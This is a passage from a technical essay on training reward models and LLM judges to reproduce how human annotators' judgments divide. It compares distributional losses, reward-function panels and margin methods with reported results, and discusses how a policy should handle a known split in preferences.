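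The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. In MSP-Podcast, at least five people labeled the emotions in each speech clip, and in GoEmotions, a few people labeled the emotions in each Reddit comment. The researchers compared the trained model with the untrained model, a version trained without the weight, and a version whose reward was the probability it gave to the majority label. In the table, "distance" is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each label, so lower is better. F1 measures how well the model's top answer matches the majority label, counting each label equally.

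| Reward | ChaosNLI distance | ChaosNLI F1 | MSP-Podcast distance | MSP-Podcast F1 | GoEmotions distance | GoEmotions F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.375 | 0.473 | 0.640 | 0.266 | 0.681 | 0.345 |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 0.650 | 0.580 | 0.233 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Shares, no weight | 0.192 | 0.686 | 0.550 | 0.276 | 0.449 | 0.544 |
| Shares, weighted | 0.181 | 0.758 | 0.544 | 0.301 | 0.465 | 0.589 |

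The paper's headline gain of up to 16.7% in F1 is the relative increase from 0.650 to 0.758 on ChaosNLI, or about 11 points. On GoEmotions, the full method did no better than the majority reward.

The first two rows are more relevant to what a single label removes. On ChaosNLI, the majority reward made the model better at naming the most common answer but moved its reported shares further from people's than before training. This comes close to the missing experiment, because the model and items stayed the same and only the reward changed. The items aren't preferences, though. Also, on the two emotion datasets, the majority reward moved the model's shares closer to people's, perhaps because they started so far away.

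The weight can't work quite as intended. All outputs for an item have the same weight, so a weight of 0.94 multiplies both the rewards and their standard deviation by 0.94, and the weight cancels almost exactly when GRPO divides one by the other. Only unanimous items, which have a weight of zero, are treated differently. They drop out of training, which removes 2,963 of the 12,955 clips in MSP-Podcast. Each result also comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference between the last two rows.

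One example in the paper shows that a model can learn to spread its probabilities without learning how people's judgments divide. Asked how one sentence related to another, 45% of annotators said it followed, 17% said it was neutral and 38% said it contradicted the other. The untrained model put 100% on contradiction. The trained model put 20% on "followed", 30% on contradiction and 50% on neutral, the answer the fewest annotators chose.

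### The same target with ordinary training

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary when a model's probabilities are directly available. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, read a judge's probabilities from the word that states its verdict and train them with

$$\alpha\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q,r)$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the annotators' shares $p$ and the judge's probabilities $q$. The second is the usual loss for predicting the most common label $r$, included to stabilise training. Because a few annotators give only a rough estimate of the true shares, the method also shifts the recorded shares slightly before each update, in the direction that most increases the judge's error.

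The table shows the KL divergence from people's answers for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Each sentence pair in SNLI has five annotators, while some pairs of chatbot responses in MT-Bench have only one.

| Training | SNLI | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Shares, without the shifts | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Shares, with the shifts | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Almost all the improvement on SNLI came from the shares, while on MT-Bench the shares alone made no difference and the shifts produced the whole gain. Accuracy on MT-Bench barely changed, from 63.0% with the most common label to 63.6% with the full method. When a pair has only one recorded judgment, its shares are 100% for that answer and the two terms of the loss are identical, so there is no extra information to learn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets have one annotation per item.

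Label smoothing is a cheaper alternative. It takes some probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the answers, by the same amount on every item, so it can't teach the model which items divide people. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested it on ChaosNLI by measuring the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of people's answers. The correlation was 0.49 after training on majority labels, no higher than 0.49 at any of five levels of smoothing, and 0.64 after training on the share of people who gave each answer.

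Kohli also varied the number of annotators. Ten per item gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items were the most contested. The number of items stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to spread 10,000 judgments over 1,000 pairs or over 10,000. Training on shares also helps with data other than sentence pairs. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that it reduced KL divergence by 32% on average over three datasets of images and text, with accuracy at least as high.

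### A panel of reward functions

Halpern and colleagues keep the disagreement in the reward model itself. They train several reward functions that each score every response, and each function counts as a vote for the response it scores higher. If five of eight equally weighted functions score condolence reply A higher and three score B higher, together they reproduce the 62.5–37.5 split.

Let $p^*$ be the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response in a pair, and $\hat p$ the total weight of the functions that do. A panel is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

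$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and pairs of responses. Their main theorem states that a panel of order $1/\varepsilon$ functions is always enough, however many people there are. It's easy to see why. Suppose we draw $k$ people at random and use a reward function that reproduces each person's preferences. The squared error on a pair then averages $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 people, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points, and at least one possible panel of 25 must do as well as the average.

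The theorem gives no method for finding the panel, and finding a perfect one is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even if the developer knows the exact shares for every pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore build a panel one function at a time. The first function fits the annotators' shares, each later function fits the remaining error, and the procedure readjusts all the weights after every addition.

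They built panels of up to eight functions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets. Three datasets averaged 3.5 to 7.6 human judgments per pair, and the fourth and largest had ten scores per pair from models. In many cases, two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts than any single function could, and the gains faded after about six. But this comparison treats a single function's preference as all or nothing, which puts it 37.5 points off on the condolence replies. A Bradley–Terry model that reports $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ can output 62.5% for that pair, so a fairer test would compare the panels with such a model trained on the same shares.

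The advantage of a panel is that each function can train its own policy, so one policy could write warm replies and another practical ones. Instead of training the policies, the team tested whether the functions differed by using each one to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were clearly different.

Matching how people split on every pair of responses still doesn't guarantee the right shares when they choose among three or more. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favorite. If all six rankings are equally common, every pair also splits evenly, but B is the favorite of a third of people. A developer who wants to know how many people would put B first has to ask them to choose among all three.

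### Smaller changes to an ordinary reward model

An earlier method needs no new human judgments. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge each training pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin:

$$m=\frac{|v-n/2|}{n/2}$$

where $v$ of the $n$ votes favor one response. A ten-to-nil vote gives a margin of 1, seven to three gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. The reward model then minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)$, which demands a larger lead where the votes agree.

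To test it, three people estimated how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The improvement is small enough to be due to chance. Also, ten samples from one model measure how much that model varies, not how much people disagree.

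The margin also doesn't train the reward model to match the share of votes. With a margin of zero, the loss is the ordinary one, which keeps falling as the recorded winner's lead in reward grows. Because the margin ignores which way the votes went, ten votes against the recorded winner produce the same large margin as ten votes for it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces each response's single score with a distribution over a fixed scale of ratings. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

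$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_s p_A(s)\,P(s_B<s)$$

Training maximises this probability for the recorded winner. The paper argues that such a model can represent disagreement between annotators, because the distribution of scores for a response that some people love and others hate can have a peak at each end of the scale.

The model can represent such a response, but it can't learn to do so from labels that record only winners. Suppose people divide evenly over the condolence replies. The data fit perfectly if A's ratings are half 2s and half 8s while B always gets a 5, but they fit equally well if the two replies' ratings are swapped. When every label for a pair has the same winner, training pushes the winner's ratings up and the loser's down. A variant that also uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" helps determine the level of the ratings, but one such label still doesn't record how people differ.

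The method's 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks that test whether a model picks the better response, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models. But on the human votes in PPE Preference, the method's best version scored 65.3, below the 68.3 scored by DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. None of these scores measures whether the spread of the ratings matches the spread of people's opinions.

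### What the shares leave out

Typically, three readers judge each pair. If 20% of people see a tie, a group of three will include none of them about half the time. A proper scoring rule can average out such errors during training, but a developer who wants to know whether a particular pair is contested needs more people. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about 20 annotators per item are enough to estimate how polarised they are, and that further annotators add little.

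A judge trained on how English-speaking contractors' judgments are split may be perfectly calibrated for those contractors and wrong for the people who use the chatbot. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which adjusts a judge's internal signals to match human ratings, notes that shares from a finite set of annotations may differ from those of the population. Collecting more annotations reduces random sampling error but doesn't correct a bias in recruitment. The single-reader method is also vulnerable to this bias, since it requires a random draw from the population the developer has in mind.

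Like single votes, shares don't record how strongly people hold a preference. The tie models described earlier don't help, because they too work from counts of answers.

The shares also leave out people's reasons. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who explained each of their judgments about pairs of sentences. A classifier given a single judgment and its explanation identified the annotator 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 from the same annotator, it was right 96.4% of the time. People evidently have stable ways of judging, which a count of their answers discards. Recovering them requires a record of who gave each answer and, ideally, why. Cao and colleagues' attribute weights recover something similar for LLM judges by estimating how much each attribute matters to a judge's decisions.

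### What the policy should do with a known split

Suppose a judge could report the readers' split perfectly. The developer would still have to decide what the policy writes to the grieving woman.

The system could always write the majority's reply, which suits 62.5% of the people who take a side. Halpern and colleagues describe three alternatives, modeled on the three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguish. The system can draw one policy at random, in proportion to its weight. This suits fewer readers but keeps outputs varied, which is useful for stories or images. It can collect answers from every policy and show them side by side or combine them into one. Or it can choose the policy that best fits the user.

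Combining works well for the condolence replies, but less well when the answers conflict. If she asks whether to skip the funeral, a reply can set out both views but can't recommend both.

Fitting the reply to the user could do better than any fixed choice, but to beat always writing A, the system has to guess her preference correctly more than 62.5% of the time. Her remark that she cannot face the funeral may be a clue, and the system could also ask her. But personalisation risks letting people hear only what they already think, which Halpern and colleagues give as one reason for keeping the panel small.

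All these alternatives assume that each side's preference is legitimate, but sometimes one side is wrong. Suppose six in ten people with no medical training prefer an explanation of a drug interaction that is reassuring but dangerously false. A judge that predicts 60% is correct about their preferences, but a policy that gave the false explanation to six in ten users would endanger them. So would a policy that presented it as a reasonable alternative. The same objection applies to a request for abuse when a large minority enjoys the abuse. The developer needs a separate check for accuracy and harm, and should use the share of people who prefer each response only to choose among responses that pass it.

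On highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues consider a neutral answer, or a refusal if necessary, often safer than mirroring the population's views. They add that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can still frame the question in one side's favor.

They also propose removing reward functions that disagree with annotators far more often than the best possible function does, and prove that this needn't reduce calibration much. This rules out little when annotators are divided. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority on a pair, so even the best function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator at least 37% of the time. A cutoff at three times that rate would be above 100% and would remove nothing. Disagreement with annotators is also a poor sign that a function is wrong. In the drug example, most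 annotators would disagree with a function that shared a pharmacist's judgment and agree with one that preferred the false explanation.
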